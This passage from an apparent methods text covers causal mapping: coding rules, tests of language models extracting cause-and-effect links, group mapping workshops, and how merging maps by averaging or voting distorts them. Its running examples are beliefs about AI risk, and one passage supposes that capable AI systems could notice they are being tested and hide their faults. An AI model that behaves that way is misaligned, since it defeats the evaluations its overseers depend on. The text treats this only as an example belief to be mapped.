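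Researchers have disagreed about how much to standardise mapping methods. Hodgkinson argued that methods in which each person uses only their own concepts should be replaced by methods with some standard component. *On trees and triviality traps*, a reply to his criticism of an earlier study, maintains that his alternative would not have suited that study's research questions. This seems right for research into how one person thinks, but people trying to locate a disagreement need at least some concepts in common.

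A sensible compromise is to interview first and standardise later. In *Comparative Cause Mapping of Organizational Cognitions* (1994), Laukkanen interviews people in a comparable way, then interprets their various wordings as a set of standard concepts. Interviewees name the causes and effects of given topics, then the causes of those causes and the effects of those effects. Nadkarni and Nah, in *Aggregated Causal Maps*, also combine free and standardised elicitation, and they question each expert separately to avoid the biases of group discussion. With either method, the researcher can still misinterpret the interviewees, but the concepts come from the interviewees themselves.

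### Coding documents

A coder working from someone's essays and speeches can't ask the author "rather than what?" or "why does that matter?" Written rules replace some of those questions. One rule might be to split "A causes B and C" into two links. Another might settle how to code "the recession led to unemployment", which Powell and colleagues would accept as a negative link from recession to employment. A positive link from recession to unemployment means the same thing, but a comparison will count the two forms as a disagreement unless the coders agree on one.

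Coding rules written for another purpose can be badly wrong for cause maps. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts*, Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues (2026) tested language models, mostly on medical and news texts. They told coders to record only what a text states as fact, which excluded hypotheticals, claims such as "Scientists believe X causes Y", and statements that one thing does not cause another. These rules are good for collecting medical facts, but in the AI dispute they would exclude most of the forecasts and all of the sceptics' denials.

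Even suitable rules leave room for interpretation. Take this argument, loosely modelled on LeCun's: "AI improves in small steps. Each new system shows engineers what can go wrong, and they fix it before the next one. Jet engines became safe in the same way, so I don't expect us to lose control." Two careful coders might draw it as follows.

| Coding | Cause | Sign | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Release of new AI systems | + | Faults discovered |
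| First | Faults discovered | + | Faults fixed |
| First | Faults fixed | − | Loss of human control |
| Second | AI improves in small steps rather than sudden jumps | + | Engineers fix faults before the next system rather than after it |
| Second | Engineers fix faults before the next system rather than after it | − | Loss of human control |

The first coder thought the argument was mainly about learning from each release, and the second thought it was about the size of the steps. Both readings fit the text, but they suggest different policies. The first map suggests that a two-year halt to releases would make loss of control more likely, because engineers would discover fewer faults. The second map gives no reason to oppose a halt, and suggests that the sceptic should welcome a law limiting how much more capable each new system may be. An interviewer could find out which reading is right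 by asking the sceptic about such a law, but a coder with only the text has to guess or keep both maps.

Both coders left out the jet engines, which are evidence for the argument and not a cause of anything in it. They also left out at least two assumptions the argument needs: that the faults of weak systems resemble those of strong ones, and that a system won't hide its faults from engineers. The sceptic may well believe both, but didn't state either.

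Researchers usually report how often coders agree, but the plain percentage can be very misleading for cause maps. Suppose two coders fill in a table for the same 20 concepts. Each marks 20 of the 380 possible links, but they have only ten in common, so half of the links in each map are missing from the other. The coders still agree on about 95% of the possible links, mostly because neither of them marked those links.

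A common remedy is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

The two coders disagree on 5.3% of pairs. They would have disagreed on about 10% if they had placed the same number of links at random, so alpha is about 0.47, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) uses alpha to measure agreement among human coders in a study of texts from political science. Its three authors and 13 language models followed the same written instructions, so a reader can compare how well models agree with people and how well people agree with one another. The same comparison would be useful for cause maps, because it is unreasonable to expect a model to match one coder more closely than a second coder would.

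### Extraction by language models

A language model can read in minutes what would take a human coder weeks, so a researcher could give it everything published on AI risk. The evidence suggests that models are good at finding links that a text states clearly, but less dependable when they have to choose labels or work out what an author left unsaid.

Powell and Cabral (2025), in *AI-assisted causal mapping*, tested GPT-4 on interviews from the evaluation of an agriculture and nutrition programme. Expert analysts had already coded the interviews by hand. The test covered three sources, with 163 statements on about 15 pages. The model had to list every causal claim with a word-for-word quotation. People then judged whether each link had the right cause and effect, ran in the right direction, and came from a real causal claim that was not hypothetical. Without a list of standard labels, the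 model produced 180 links, 84% of which were right in every respect. With a partial list taken from the human coding, it produced 172 links, 87% of which were right.

This is good enough to be useful, but errors add up along a chain. If each link has an 84% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a chain of four links has only a 50% chance of being entirely right. It is less clear how much the model missed, because Powell and Cabral could only compare the number of links it found with the number in the human coding. There is no single correct list of links, since one coder may record two where another records five. The detailed maps differed, but the human and AI maps looked broadly similar once reduced to their most frequent general concepts. Powell and Cabral work for Causal Map, the company whose software ran the test, and they acknowledge that the sample was small and fairly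 easy.

The main concern for the AI dispute is that they told the model to ignore hypotheticals and wishes. That makes sense when people are describing what has changed in their lives, but almost every claim about AI catastrophe is hypothetical. The sceptic in the jet-engine example mentions loss of control only in a prediction. A model following this instruction might leave that out, and the map would then show the sceptic's views on engineering but none on catastrophe. A mapper could drop the instruction, but the 84% figure doesn't measure how well the model would do without it.

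The wording of the request also affects the map in other ways. White and Barbrook-Johnson (2025), in *Guidance on using large language models to extract cause-and-effect pairs from texts*, tried various instructions on GPT-4o, mainly with a paper about electric vehicles in the UK. Telling the model to expect around 50 pairs kept it from stopping at about 25, but raising the target to 75 reduced the number of pairs by about 30%. Asking for the source text of each pair sometimes halved the number, although every remaining pair then had an accurate source. White and Barbrook-Johnson kept this request in their recommended instructions because it makes the pairs easy to check.

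Their model also gave the same concept different names, listing "Increased petrol consumption in the UK", "higher aggregate consumption of petroleum fuel" and "increase in UK petrol consumption" as separate items. Of 109 labels from the paper, White and Barbrook-Johnson removed 19 as duplicates and five as errors. Concepts from the electric vehicle paper sometimes appeared in the output for other documents. The researchers recommend treating the result as a preliminary map. They did not test whether the model could tell causal claims from correlations or identify feedback loops.

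Later models do better on short, clear passages. Leitch (2026), in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, gave models 53 tests in drawing causal loop diagrams, which are cause maps that show feedback. A model passed a test only if it got every concept, direction and sign right. The eight commercial models in the main results passed between 75% and 89% of the tests. In 24 of the tests, the models had to turn a description of a system into a diagram, and these eight passed between 21 and 24 of them. Companies have since released stronger models.

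Anuyah and colleagues reported much lower scores for 13 open-source models with up to 70 billion parameters. The best of them averaged about 50% at detecting causal claims and 47% at extracting the cause and effect. These models are small by current standards, so the averages are a poor guide to what a mapper could achieve today, but the pattern of errors is more informative. The models did best on a single explicit claim within one sentence, and much worse when a claim was implicit, ran over several sentences or appeared among others. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) also found that models handled explicit claims better, and that some did much worse when the effect came before the cause, especially if the claim was implicit. The claim "We will lose control, given how companies behave" is implicit and puts the effect first.

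All the models Leitch tested, including the commercial ones, also had more trouble than usual with a test of implicit claims, in which one thing affects another through a step that the passage never names. When the instructions limited the number of links, the commercial models added extra ones in a third of the tests. A map of someone's views on AI could therefore omit the middle of an argument or include beliefs the person never expressed.

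Reading more documents won't necessarily help. *Using NLP to create preliminary causal system maps* (Fu and Barbrook-Johnson, 2025) found that the individual links in its automatically extracted maps were logical, but the overall structure reflected the literature's focus. The maps also exaggerated direct connections between policies and outcomes and underrepresented longer, more realistic chains. A map extracted from hundreds of papers on AI policy might similarly have an arrow from "regulation" to "safety" and very little in between, where most of the disagreement lies.

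Human coders don't always provide a high standard for judging a model. In *The Agentic Leash* (2026), a person and Gemini 2.5 Pro each mapped the same passage about online misinformation and AI errors. The person's map had only four concepts and five links, and the model's map included all four concepts. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026), a person and a model separately coded 20 causal diagrams. They agreed exactly on the number of paths in 18 cases, on the length of the longest path in 19, and on the number of unobserved causes in 17. All the disagreements came from four diagrams. The person had judged one unreadable, and the researchers reviewed the other three and sided with the model each time. However, this was a counting task, and the respondents had already decided what caused what.

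When a model supplies unstated beliefs, though, there may be nothing to check them against. Koçak and colleagues let models add missing premises on the reasonable assumption that each speaker meant to be coherent, but there are usually several ways to make an argument coherent. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025), OpenAI's o1 filled in the steps between causes and effects from the climate debate. Ten master's and doctoral students then judged a selection of 36 chains. Their agreement was barely above chance on whether the chains were valid (a kappa of 0.084, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and even lower on whether they were coherent (0.035). If human judges can't agree on whether a chain holds, their judgments can't confirm that a model filled it in correctly.

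*Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery* (Allein and Moens, 2026) avoids relying on such judges by checking inferred links against a database of 1,560 scientifically validated causal pairs. This tests whether a link is true, not whether the speaker believes it. If someone says that competition between AI companies could end in catastrophe, a model might insert "less safety testing" as the intermediate step. The resulting links could be true even if the speaker was thinking of a company that wins the race and seizes power.

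The safest course is to mark the model's additions as its own, as Pyrko and Dörfler mark theirs, and ask the person about them. Where there are too many people to interview, a model might ask the questions. In *A workflow for collecting and understanding stories at scale*, Powell, Caldas Cabral and Mishan describe a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's accounts and software then codes the causal claims. Such an interviewer could ask the sceptic whether small steps matter more than frequent releases, and the answer would be better evidence than either coder's guess.

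## Merging maps by discussion

Two maps connect only where they share a concept. To merge the takeover map with the sceptical one, someone must first decide which phrases refer to the same concept, and everything learned from comparing the maps depends on that decision.

### Deciding when two concepts are the same

Wording is a poor guide to which labels should be merged. Causal Map's *Assessing change in (cognitive models of) systems over time* describes an automatic coding that produced thousands of labels, including "rising prices", "inflation" and "cost of living increase". Most people would merge the first two but hesitate over the third, because a family's cost of living can rise with its rent while prices in general hardly change.

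It is harder to notice when people use the same words for different things. In *Negotiation in Strategy Making Teams*, Ackermann and Eden (2011) mapped the strategic thinking of three management teams in one multinational company. Some statements looked alike across the three maps but usually meant different things. Ackermann and Eden could tell from the links, which recorded what each team thought would cause the thing described and what would follow from it.

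A contrast also clarifies what someone means, as Georgiou notes in *Messing about in transformations* (2012). Two people might both say "loss of human control", but the one who fears a takeover might add "rather than being able to switch the systems off", while the one who fears a gradual loss might add "rather than governments needing our work and taxes".

Different links don't prove that two concepts differ, though. Economists who disagree about the causes of unemployment still mean the same thing by it, and a mapper who joined concepts only when their causes matched could never show a disagreement about causes. Asking each person about a specific case works better. For example, the mapper could ask whether humans have lost control if no AI system ever disobeys its owner but, forty years from now, elections make no difference to what happens. Someone who says yes is using "loss of human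 control" for an end state, however it comes about.

If the mapper joins the two meanings, the merged map has one disaster with several causal paths leading to it. It shows that the two pessimists disagree about how the disaster would happen but broadly agree on the outcome, which is roughly true of Christiano and of Kulveit and colleagues. But it also makes the sceptic's belief that engineers will find and fix faults seem like a reply to both pessimists. Fixing faults does little for people whose governments no longer need them, and the sceptic may never have claimed that it would.

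If the mapper keeps the meanings separate, the sceptic's link has to lead to one of them, presumably the sudden seizure of power. The map then shows that the sceptic has not answered the gradual account. However, it also makes the two pessimists seem to disagree more than they do, as if they feared unrelated disasters.

A third option is to keep both concepts and link each to a more general one, such as "people can no longer influence what happens". Ackermann and Eden did something similar with the three management teams, merging statements that seemed to mean the same thing and only linking those that might not.

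Combining opposites also causes problems. Slides by Causal Map (2026) describe someone who ate enough one day and felt lively, and ate less the day before and felt weak. A mapper could reduce both remarks to a single positive link from food to energy, but this hides what the person said and makes it more general. Similarly, "companies that skip safety tests will lose control of their systems" does not imply "companies that test thoroughly will keep control", and a pessimist may well believe the first and reject the second.

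### From separate interviews to one map

In SODA, the analyst makes a first attempt at these decisions and the group then corrects it. Ackermann and Eden describe the procedure in a chapter of *Systems Modelling Theory and Practice* (Pidd, 2004). An interview of 45 to 60 minutes typically yields a map of 90 to 120 statements, so ten interviews produce about a thousand. For studies of projects that went wrong, Ackermann and Eden have combined interviews and documents into models of more than 2,000 statements.

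The analyst enters all the maps into one computer model, which records who made each statement, and then looks for statements that might match. Word searches find similar phrasing, and the software can pick out themes that recur across the maps. The analyst can also prepare for this during the interviews by asking each person about things that others have raised.

Suppose one interviewee spoke of "releasing systems before testing is finished" and another of "shipping models that nobody has tested properly". The analyst examines the links around both statements, decides that they match and merges them into one concept. The software then attaches both sets of links to it, so one person's causes and the other's consequences are now linked to the same concept. The log keeps the original wordings in case either person objects.

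A third interviewee spoke of "releasing small upgrades every few months rather than saving them for one big launch". This is also a kind of early release, but it could be done out of caution, so the analyst would keep it separate. If it seems to affect something in another person's map and nobody has said so, the analyst can add a tentative dotted link for the group to confirm or remove.

The group then meets to work on the merged map. Several hundred statements on one screen would overwhelm most people, so the facilitator starts with an overview of the main goals and issues and then shows one part at a time. Members change the wording, add beliefs, remove links and discuss what to do. Ackermann and Eden aim for a view that most members feel is partly their own, even if they don't all agree with it.

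The procedure is riskier with published documents because their authors aren't there to correct anything. Ackermann and Eden warn that maps made from text tend to form separate clusters, and that analysts are tempted to connect them with links that seem obvious. In a merged map of published AI threat models, the analyst might have supplied every link between one author's scenario and another's.

Interviewing everyone separately also takes a lot of time. In *Surveying applications of Strategic Options Development and Analysis (SODA)*, a review of 200 articles, Abuabara and Paucar-Caceres (2021) describe this as the main reason direct group mapping came to replace individual interviews. They also found that people mostly used SODA to model a problem and reach a common understanding of it, and less to support negotiation. Many published examples are therefore weak evidence about whether SODA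 can bring opponents to an agreement.

### Mapping together in a workshop

When a group builds its map directly, members can write statements on oval cards and stick them to a wall, or a facilitator can type what people say into software shown on a shared screen. With networked computers, participants type in their own statements and links, which appear on the shared screen without names. An employee of an AI company could add "our safety tests are too short" without colleagues knowing who wrote it, but the facilitator's screen shows who entered what.

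Participants can also use the computers to rate statements, for example by how serious a risk is or how much they want something done. Typing in parallel is quick, but the group still has to talk about what everyone typed. In the 2004 chapter, Ackermann and Eden say that workshops typically use the networked computers for only 20–30% of the time. In the meetings at the multinational, participants used them for about 70% of the time.

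The software recorded every entry in those meetings, and a researcher who had not attended them analysed the logs. Each team had eight or nine senior managers. They first typed in their own views with little regard for anyone else's, then stopped, sometimes for as long as ten minutes, and read the screen. After that, many of their contributions extended points others had made. Some managers kept linking only their own statements, while others spent most of their time linking statements colleagues had written.

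At first, managers also gave higher ratings to statements they had written or that were directly linked to their own, but authorship mattered less as the group developed the map. To find out whose priorities were similar, the researchers calculated the correlation between each pair of managers' ratings. In the sample they published, the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.96. Two managers' ratings can be highly correlated and still differ. If one rates three options 50, 70 and 90 and another rates them 50, 60 and 70, the correlation is 1, but the first is much keener on the third option.

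Within a month, most of the managers met again to work on a merged map of all three companies. Three people, one from each company, shared each laptop, and every trio contributed to every part of the map. By the time they set priorities, they were mostly choosing among new or reworded options, so they had less reason to defend their original ones.

This is useful evidence of how people behave in such meetings, but it comes from a single organisation and has no comparison group, and Ackermann and Eden ran the meetings themselves. The managers also shared an employer and needed a common strategy, whereas people on opposite sides of the AI dispute don't have to agree on anything. A somewhat closer precedent is *Knowledge Acquisition Using Group Support Systems* (Pyrko, Eden and Howick, 2019), in which experts from seven European cities used the same kind of system in three one-day workshops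 to map how the risks facing cities affect one another.

### Mapping the risks of Shetland's energy supply

The Shetland Islands had no electricity link to the British mainland, and their main power station was nearing the end of its life. Scottish Hydro Electric Power Distribution, the local network company, was testing ways to use more renewable energy before planning a replacement. It asked a team of academics to identify the risks. Companies usually list risks one by one in a register, as if each were independent. *Systemic risk elicitation* (Ackermann, Howick and colleagues, 2014) presents the academics' project as a way to engage many stakeholders and understand how risks affect one another. An earlier paper, *Managing projects in an uncertain and volatile world* (Ackermann, Howick and colleagues, 2012), describes the first three workshops in detail.

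One workshop was for the project team, made up of university researchers and the company's project managers. Another was for Shetlanders, including councillors and wind farm owners, and the third was for the company's technical staff. Each had eight to 16 participants and lasted four to five hours.

Each pair of participants shared a laptop. They first typed in every risk they could think of, and the facilitator grouped the risks by theme on the shared screen so that gaps would stand out. They then linked the risks, and explaining the links prompted them to think of more risks.

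The facilitator next picked out the risks that had substantial links in both directions. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much damage each would do. They also judged which were most likely to occur in the next six months, and which by 2013, when the company had to confirm its plans to the regulator. The pairs discussed their ratings with each other when the results appeared on the screen.

| Workshop | Risk statements | Links | Links per statement |
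|---|---|---|---|
| Project team | 145 | 150 | 1.0 |
| Shetlanders | 207 | 290 | 1.4 |
| Technical staff | 156 | 197 | 1.3 |

The first map has barely enough links to connect its 145 statements, which takes at least 144. The first workshop was a pilot and spent more time on themes, which left less time for links. The small number of links therefore doesn't mean that the project team thought the risks were mostly unrelated. The Shetlanders' map was the largest partly because more people took part.

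Afterwards, the researchers sent out workbooks so that participants could add to the maps, but got little back. Interviews after the second and third workshops produced more material. The researchers then looked for the most influential risks and for feedback loops in each map.

The three maps were never merged, because the company found it useful to know which mix of people had produced each group's insights. The participants were there to inform the company and did not have to agree with each other. Risks that emerged in all three workshops still received extra weight. Spekkink (2025) describes a project that did merge its maps, which 25 people with a stake in the ecology of Dutch farm ditches had drawn in six workshops.

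Howick, Ackermann and colleagues report in *Learning from Mixed OR Method Practice* that the technical staff held a second workshop 13 months after their first to see how the risks had changed. Many of the uncertainties from the workshops went into a decision tree, a model of choices and their possible outcomes, that the company used to compare designs for a new power plant. The company reported that the workshops had affected which risks it covered in its assessments, including those it sent to the regulator. It went on to use risk workshops in later projects.

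It is hard to tell how much difference the workshops made. The company's first project manager valued the wider range of perspectives, but his successor struggled to name any effect on day-to-day risk assessment and pointed out that nobody could know what would have happened without the workshops. The 17 participants who gave feedback gave it mostly to the people who had designed the workshops. The regulator and a key supplier had not taken part. People who hadn't attended found the maps overwhelming, so the researchers reported the results partly as lists.

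### Agreed maps and holder-marked maps

A group's agreed map contains what its members are willing to accept together. A holder-marked map keeps everyone's beliefs, including incompatible ones, and records who holds each link. Groups that need to act usually want an agreed map, but a holder-marked map is much better for studying a dispute, because an agreed map tends to lose the links that people disagree about.

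A software log records who entered each link, but that isn't enough to make a holder-marked map, which has to show who believes each link. Managers at the multinational often linked two statements written by other people, and Ackermann and Eden suggest that this was sometimes an attempt at persuasion. Colleagues who left such a link alone may have agreed with it or may not have noticed it. By the end, each manager seemed to have helped write or amend at least two-thirds of the map, but that doesn't show that they believed what was in it. To mark holders properly, someone has to ask each person about each link.

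The three small maps of takeover, gradual loss and scepticism can be merged by hand. They list 11 concepts between them. "Competition between developers" appears twice, "early release" twice and "loss of human control" three times, so combining the repeats leaves seven. None of the eight links appears in more than one map, so the merged map keeps all eight. In the table below, T marks a link from the takeover map, G from the gradual-loss map and S from the sceptical map. An empty cell means nobody mentioned a link.

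| Cause (row) / effect (column) | Early release | Unintended goals | Roles handed to AI | Dependence on people | Faults fixed | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | + T | | + G | | | |
| Early release | | + T | | | + S | |
| Unintended goals | | | | | | + T |
| Roles handed to AI | | | | − G | | |
| Dependence on people | | | | | | − G |
| Faults fixed | | | | | | − S |

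Every link appears in only one person's map, so a map limited to links that all three people have stated would be empty, even though they may agree about a great deal.

The merged map also has a path that nobody drew. It runs from competition to early release, then to faults fixed, and then to loss of control. This path is negative, so it implies that competition makes loss of control less likely. The other two paths from competition to loss of control, which come from the takeover and gradual-loss maps, are positive. The person who fears a takeover contributed the first link of the negative path, and the sceptic contributed the second and third. The negative path is an aggregation artifact, a feature that results from how the maps were merged and not from anything a contributor believes.

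The artifact depends on whether "early release" is treated as the same concept in both maps. If it means skipping safety tests in one map and releasing small upgrades in the other, it should be split into two concepts. The third path then disappears, because competition no longer leads to anything in the sceptical map. If it means the same thing in both, the sceptic can be asked whether competition brings releases forward. A sceptic who says yes has accepted every link in the path and should probably conclude that competition has a safety benefit. Averaging the three tables would not show whether the two maps mean the same thing by "early release".

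Completing the holder marks would take 16 questions, since each of the eight links has two people who have not yet commented on it. This is far less work than asking all three people about all 42 ordered pairs of concepts. The most useful answer might be about the sceptic's link from early release to faults fixed. The person who fears a takeover could reject that link, arguing that capable systems will notice when they are being tested and hide their faults. The two could then discuss what evidence might settle this specific disagreement.

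### Whether joint action needs a shared map

For decades, management researchers have disputed the idea that people must share a view of a problem before they can act on it together. In *Exploring the Need for a Shared Cognitive Map* (1992), Kim Langfield-Smith questioned whether a group needs a shared map at all. In the same year, Michel Bougon, who had earlier mapped the beliefs of the Utrecht musicians, proposed an alternative called a congregate map. It connects people's individual maps through labels that they all use, although each person may attach a different meaning to them. In *Maps for Managers*, Fiol and Huff also argue against relying on one map. They think managers need a portfolio of different kinds, and that the interactions among the maps matter as much as what each does separately.

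"Loss of human control" could easily be such a label. People who fear a takeover and people who fear a gradual loss could sign the same open letter against it, and the letter might get more signatures because it doesn't define the phrase. They would disagree once they had to choose a policy, because making AI systems obedient would satisfy only the first group.

Ackermann and Eden take a middle position. They don't expect a team to reach complete consensus, but they want its members to understand one another well enough not to be surprised by what their colleagues do after the meeting. They warn that people who never explain what they mean may wrongly assume they agree, and so misjudge what they have agreed to do.

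The merged example suggests that a coalition can work with much less than a shared map, as long as its members know where they differ. The people with the takeover and gradual-loss maps could, for different reasons, support the same measure to reduce competition. The sceptic might oppose the measure if it also slowed the releases through which engineers learn about faults.

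## Merging maps by calculation and the distortions it brings

An analyst who can't get several people into one room can still merge their individual maps by arithmetic. This is quick and applies the same rule to everyone. But the merged map can contain paths and loops that none of the contributors would recognise, and the contributors aren't present to object to them.

### Averaging link by link

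Most work on merging by calculation concerns fuzzy cognitive maps, whose links carry strengths from −1 to 1. Schuerkamp, Giabbanelli and colleagues (2023), in *How to Combine Models?*, describe the default method. The analyst puts every concept and every link from anybody's map into the merged map, then gives each link the average of the strengths people gave it, ignoring anyone who didn't draw it:

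merged strength = sum of the strengths given ÷ number of people who drew the link.

The alternative is to count a missing link as 0 and divide by the whole group. Suppose two of ten experts draw a link from competition to loss of control, and both give it a strength of 0.9. The merged strength is 1.8 ÷ 2 = 0.9 by the default method and 1.8 ÷ 10 = 0.18 by the alternative.

The better figure depends on why the other eight left the link out. Using 0.18 counts their silence as disagreement, which is a mistake if they never thought about the link. If they considered the link and rejected it, using 0.9 presents the view of a fifth of the group as if everyone shared it. Schuerkamp and colleagues illustrate this second danger with a participant who wrongly believes that exercise makes people eat so much more that the extra food outweighs the benefits. The default method keeps that belief in the merged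 map.

Even an explicit denial of a link may not affect its merged strength. The formula in Aminpour Mohammadabadi (2020), *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of Stakeholders to Understand Social-Ecological Systems*, divides the sum of the values given to a link by the number of people who gave it a value other than zero. A sceptic who considers the link and enters 0 therefore drops out of the average. If three experts give 0.9 and seven give 0, the merged strength is still 0.9.

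The effect grows along a chain. If only the same two experts draw three successive links, all at 0.9, multiplying the strengths gives 0.73 by the default method and 0.006 by the alternative. The default divides by the number of experts who drew each link, so it makes one eccentric's story as strong as a consensus. The alternative nearly erases a detailed story that only specialists know, because it divides by everyone. An analyst can avoid much of this problem by printing the counts beside the average, for example "0.9: two drew it, one denied it, seven silent".

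Asking people how confident they are doesn't fully solve this. For one version of its merged maps, *Participatory modelling for poverty alleviation using fuzzy cognitive maps* multiplies each link's strength by the participant's confidence in it. A strong effect of 0.9 held with a confidence of 0.5 becomes 0.45, the same as a moderate effect of 0.45 held with full confidence.

The strengths matter because analysts use them to run simulations. Each concept has a level from 0 to 1, and the analyst recalculates all the levels until they settle. In a simple version, the new level of concept j is

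f(Σ_i w_ij × level of i), where f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

and w_ij is the strength of the link from i to j. The function f keeps the result between 0 and 1. If Y has only one cause, X, then raising X from 0 to 1 moves Y from 0.50 to 0.71 when the link is 0.9, but only to 0.54 when it is 0.18. These levels are not probabilities. A concept that nothing affects settles at 0.50, which doesn't mean that it has an even chance of happening. As Schuerkamp and colleagues point out, the rounds of calculation don't represent time either, so a simulation can help to compare policies but can't say when something will happen.

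### Union, majority and intersection

The default method, the union rule, keeps every link that anyone drew. A majority rule keeps a link only if more than half the group drew it, and an intersection rule keeps it only if everyone did. All three rules keep the links that everyone drew and add none that no one drew. Schuerkamp and colleagues also ask which features of the individual maps remain after merging.

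| Rule | Connected if every map is | Has a loop if every map does | Loop-free if every map is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | No | No | No |
| Intersection | No | No | Yes |

For the three small maps of takeover, gradual loss and scepticism, even the majority rule leaves no links at all.

Majority voting can also remove an idea that everyone shares. Three people might each describe a self-reinforcing loop by which humans lose influence, one running through the economy, one through politics and one through culture. The majority map would contain no loop, even though all three people believe there is one.

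Researchers have proposed many refinements, but Schuerkamp and colleagues found little guidance on choosing among them. Of the nine procedures in their review, including the default, only two dealt with which concepts or links to leave out. None came with explicit criteria for a good merged map.

### Four distortions in numbers

Averaging the weights on a link can cancel out opposing judgements. Suppose a pessimist thinks that releasing capable systems early makes loss of control more likely, and gives the link a weight of +0.8. A sceptic thinks early release makes it less likely, because engineers learn from it, and gives −0.8. The average is 0. A government reading the merged map would conclude that the timing of releases doesn't matter, though both experts think it does.

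The conflict can be harder to see in a larger group. If five people answer +0.8 and three answer −0.8, the average is +0.2, which looks like mild agreement although nobody in the group thinks the effect is mild. The median is +0.8, which hides the three dissenters entirely. Reporting the positive and negative answers separately is safer.

**Merging can join separate beliefs into one path.** One expert believes that strict safety rules in one country push AI development abroad (+0.7). Another believes that development abroad reduces safety testing because companies working there do less of it (−0.8). Under the default method, the merged map has a path from strict rules to testing with a strength of 0.7 × −0.8 = −0.56.

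The first expert may think that other countries test just as carefully, and the second may think that rules don't drive companies away. If so, neither believes that strict rules reduce testing. Averaging each link's weight over both experts weakens the path to 0.35 × −0.4 = −0.14 but doesn't remove it.

Such paths accumulate quickly. If ten people each name a different cause and a different effect of one shared concept, the merged map has 100 paths through that concept, and 90 of them join one person's cause to another person's effect.

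**Majority voting can produce a loop.** Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, imagine an aid agency that consults three experts about famine. The first thinks crop yields affect famine, which affects political conflict. The second thinks famine affects conflict, which affects yields. The third thinks conflict affects yields, which affect famine. Two of the three experts support each link in the loop from yields to famine to conflict and back to yields.

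| Link | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop yields → famine | Yes | No | Yes |
| Famine → conflict | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conflict → crop yields | No | Yes | Yes |

Two of the three experts support each link, so the majority map runs from yields to famine to conflict and back to yields, although none of the experts drew a loop. This matters to the agency because the merged map suggests that peace would improve harvests and so prevent famine, while the first expert thinks peace would do nothing for either.

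Averaging experts' probabilities for each step can give a different result from averaging their final answers. Suppose catastrophe requires two steps, and two experts treat the steps as independent. The first gives each step a probability of 0.9, so she puts catastrophe at 0.81. The second gives each step 0.1 and puts catastrophe at 0.01. Their final answers average 0.41. But if the analyst averages their probabilities for each step first, both steps come to 0.5, and multiplying them gives 0.25.

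Writing p₁ and p₂ for the two experts' probabilities of the first step, and q₁ and q₂ for the second, the gap between the two methods is

(p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂) / 4,

here 0.8 × 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.16. It disappears only if the experts agree about at least one step. With five steps instead of two, averaging the final answers gives about 30%, and averaging the steps gives about 3%.

Both methods have some justification. Averaging the final answers makes the steps dependent, although both experts called them independent. The merged probability of the second step is 0.5, but it rises to 0.41 ÷ 0.5 = 0.82 once the first step has happened. This dependence is reasonable for someone who doesn't know which expert to trust, because if the first step happens, that is evidence for the expert who expected it. But it misrepresents what either expert believes about causes.

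Averaging the experts' probabilities for each step keeps the steps independent but can override the experts' agreement about the overall risk. If one expert gives the two steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, both put catastrophe at 9%. Averaging gives each step a probability of 0.5, which raises the risk of catastrophe to 25%. People worried by different steps in an AI threat model could therefore agree that the risk is modest and still get a merged estimate nearly three times as high.

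### Why no voting rule avoids the problem

Bradley and colleagues prove that the famine loop is not just a quirk of majority voting. With three or more concepts, no rule for merging loop-free maps can meet all four of these conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for any combination of loop-free maps.
- *Acyclicity*: the merged map never contains a loop.
- *Unbiasedness*: whether the merged map includes a link depends only on who accepts that particular link, and the rule doesn't favour yes over no or the reverse.
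- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one person whose map always becomes the merged map.

They derive this from a more general theorem about voting on logically connected claims. The idea is easiest to follow by asking which sets of people can "carry" a link, meaning that the group accepts the link when everyone in the set accepts it and everyone else rejects it.

1. Since the rule treats yes and no alike, either a given set of people carries a link or everybody outside the set does, but never both.
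2. Any three sets that carry the three links of a possible loop must have a member in common. Otherwise, nobody need accept all three links, so every individual map could be loop-free while the merged map had a loop.
3. If two sets can carry links, their overlap can too. If it couldn't, everyone outside the overlap could, by step 1. But those outsiders and the two original sets have no member in common, which step 2 forbids.
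4. For each person, either that person alone can carry a link or everyone else together can. If it were always everyone else, the overlap of all those sets could carry a link as well. That overlap contains nobody, which step 2 rules out. So one person can carry links alone, and that person is the dictator.

Majority voting avoids dictatorship because it fails at step 3. Votes from Experts 1 and 3 are enough to include the first famine link, and votes from Experts 1 and 2 are enough to include the second, but Expert 1 can't get a link included alone.

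A compromise is needed, and often the most attractive one is to put dates on the concepts. If everyone agrees on the order of events and draws arrows only from earlier events to later ones, no voting rule of this kind can create a loop. The famine loop then becomes a claim that this year's conflict damages next year's harvest, which the experts can discuss.

Another option is to require a larger majority. To rule out loops in a map with m concepts, each link must have the support of more than (m − 1)/m of the group. For seven concepts and ten experts that means nine votes, and for 20 concepts and 20 experts it means all 20. Experts on AI risk disagree so much that this rule would leave them with a very sparse map.

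A third method selects the loop-free map that differs from the individual maps in the fewest links. In the famine example, this produces a three-way tie between the experts' own maps, so the tie-breaking rule determines which expert's map becomes the group's map. Voting on the links in a fixed order, and rejecting any link that would complete a loop, also produces a loop-free map, but whoever sets the order can influence the result.

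Since cause maps can contain loops, a mapper could drop the second condition. Bradley and colleagues think that would depart too far from the usual understanding of causation. Many mappers disagree, and Schuerkamp and colleagues report that some treat loops as a sign of a good map. But these mappers can't tell by looking at a loop whether voting produced it or somebody believes in it.

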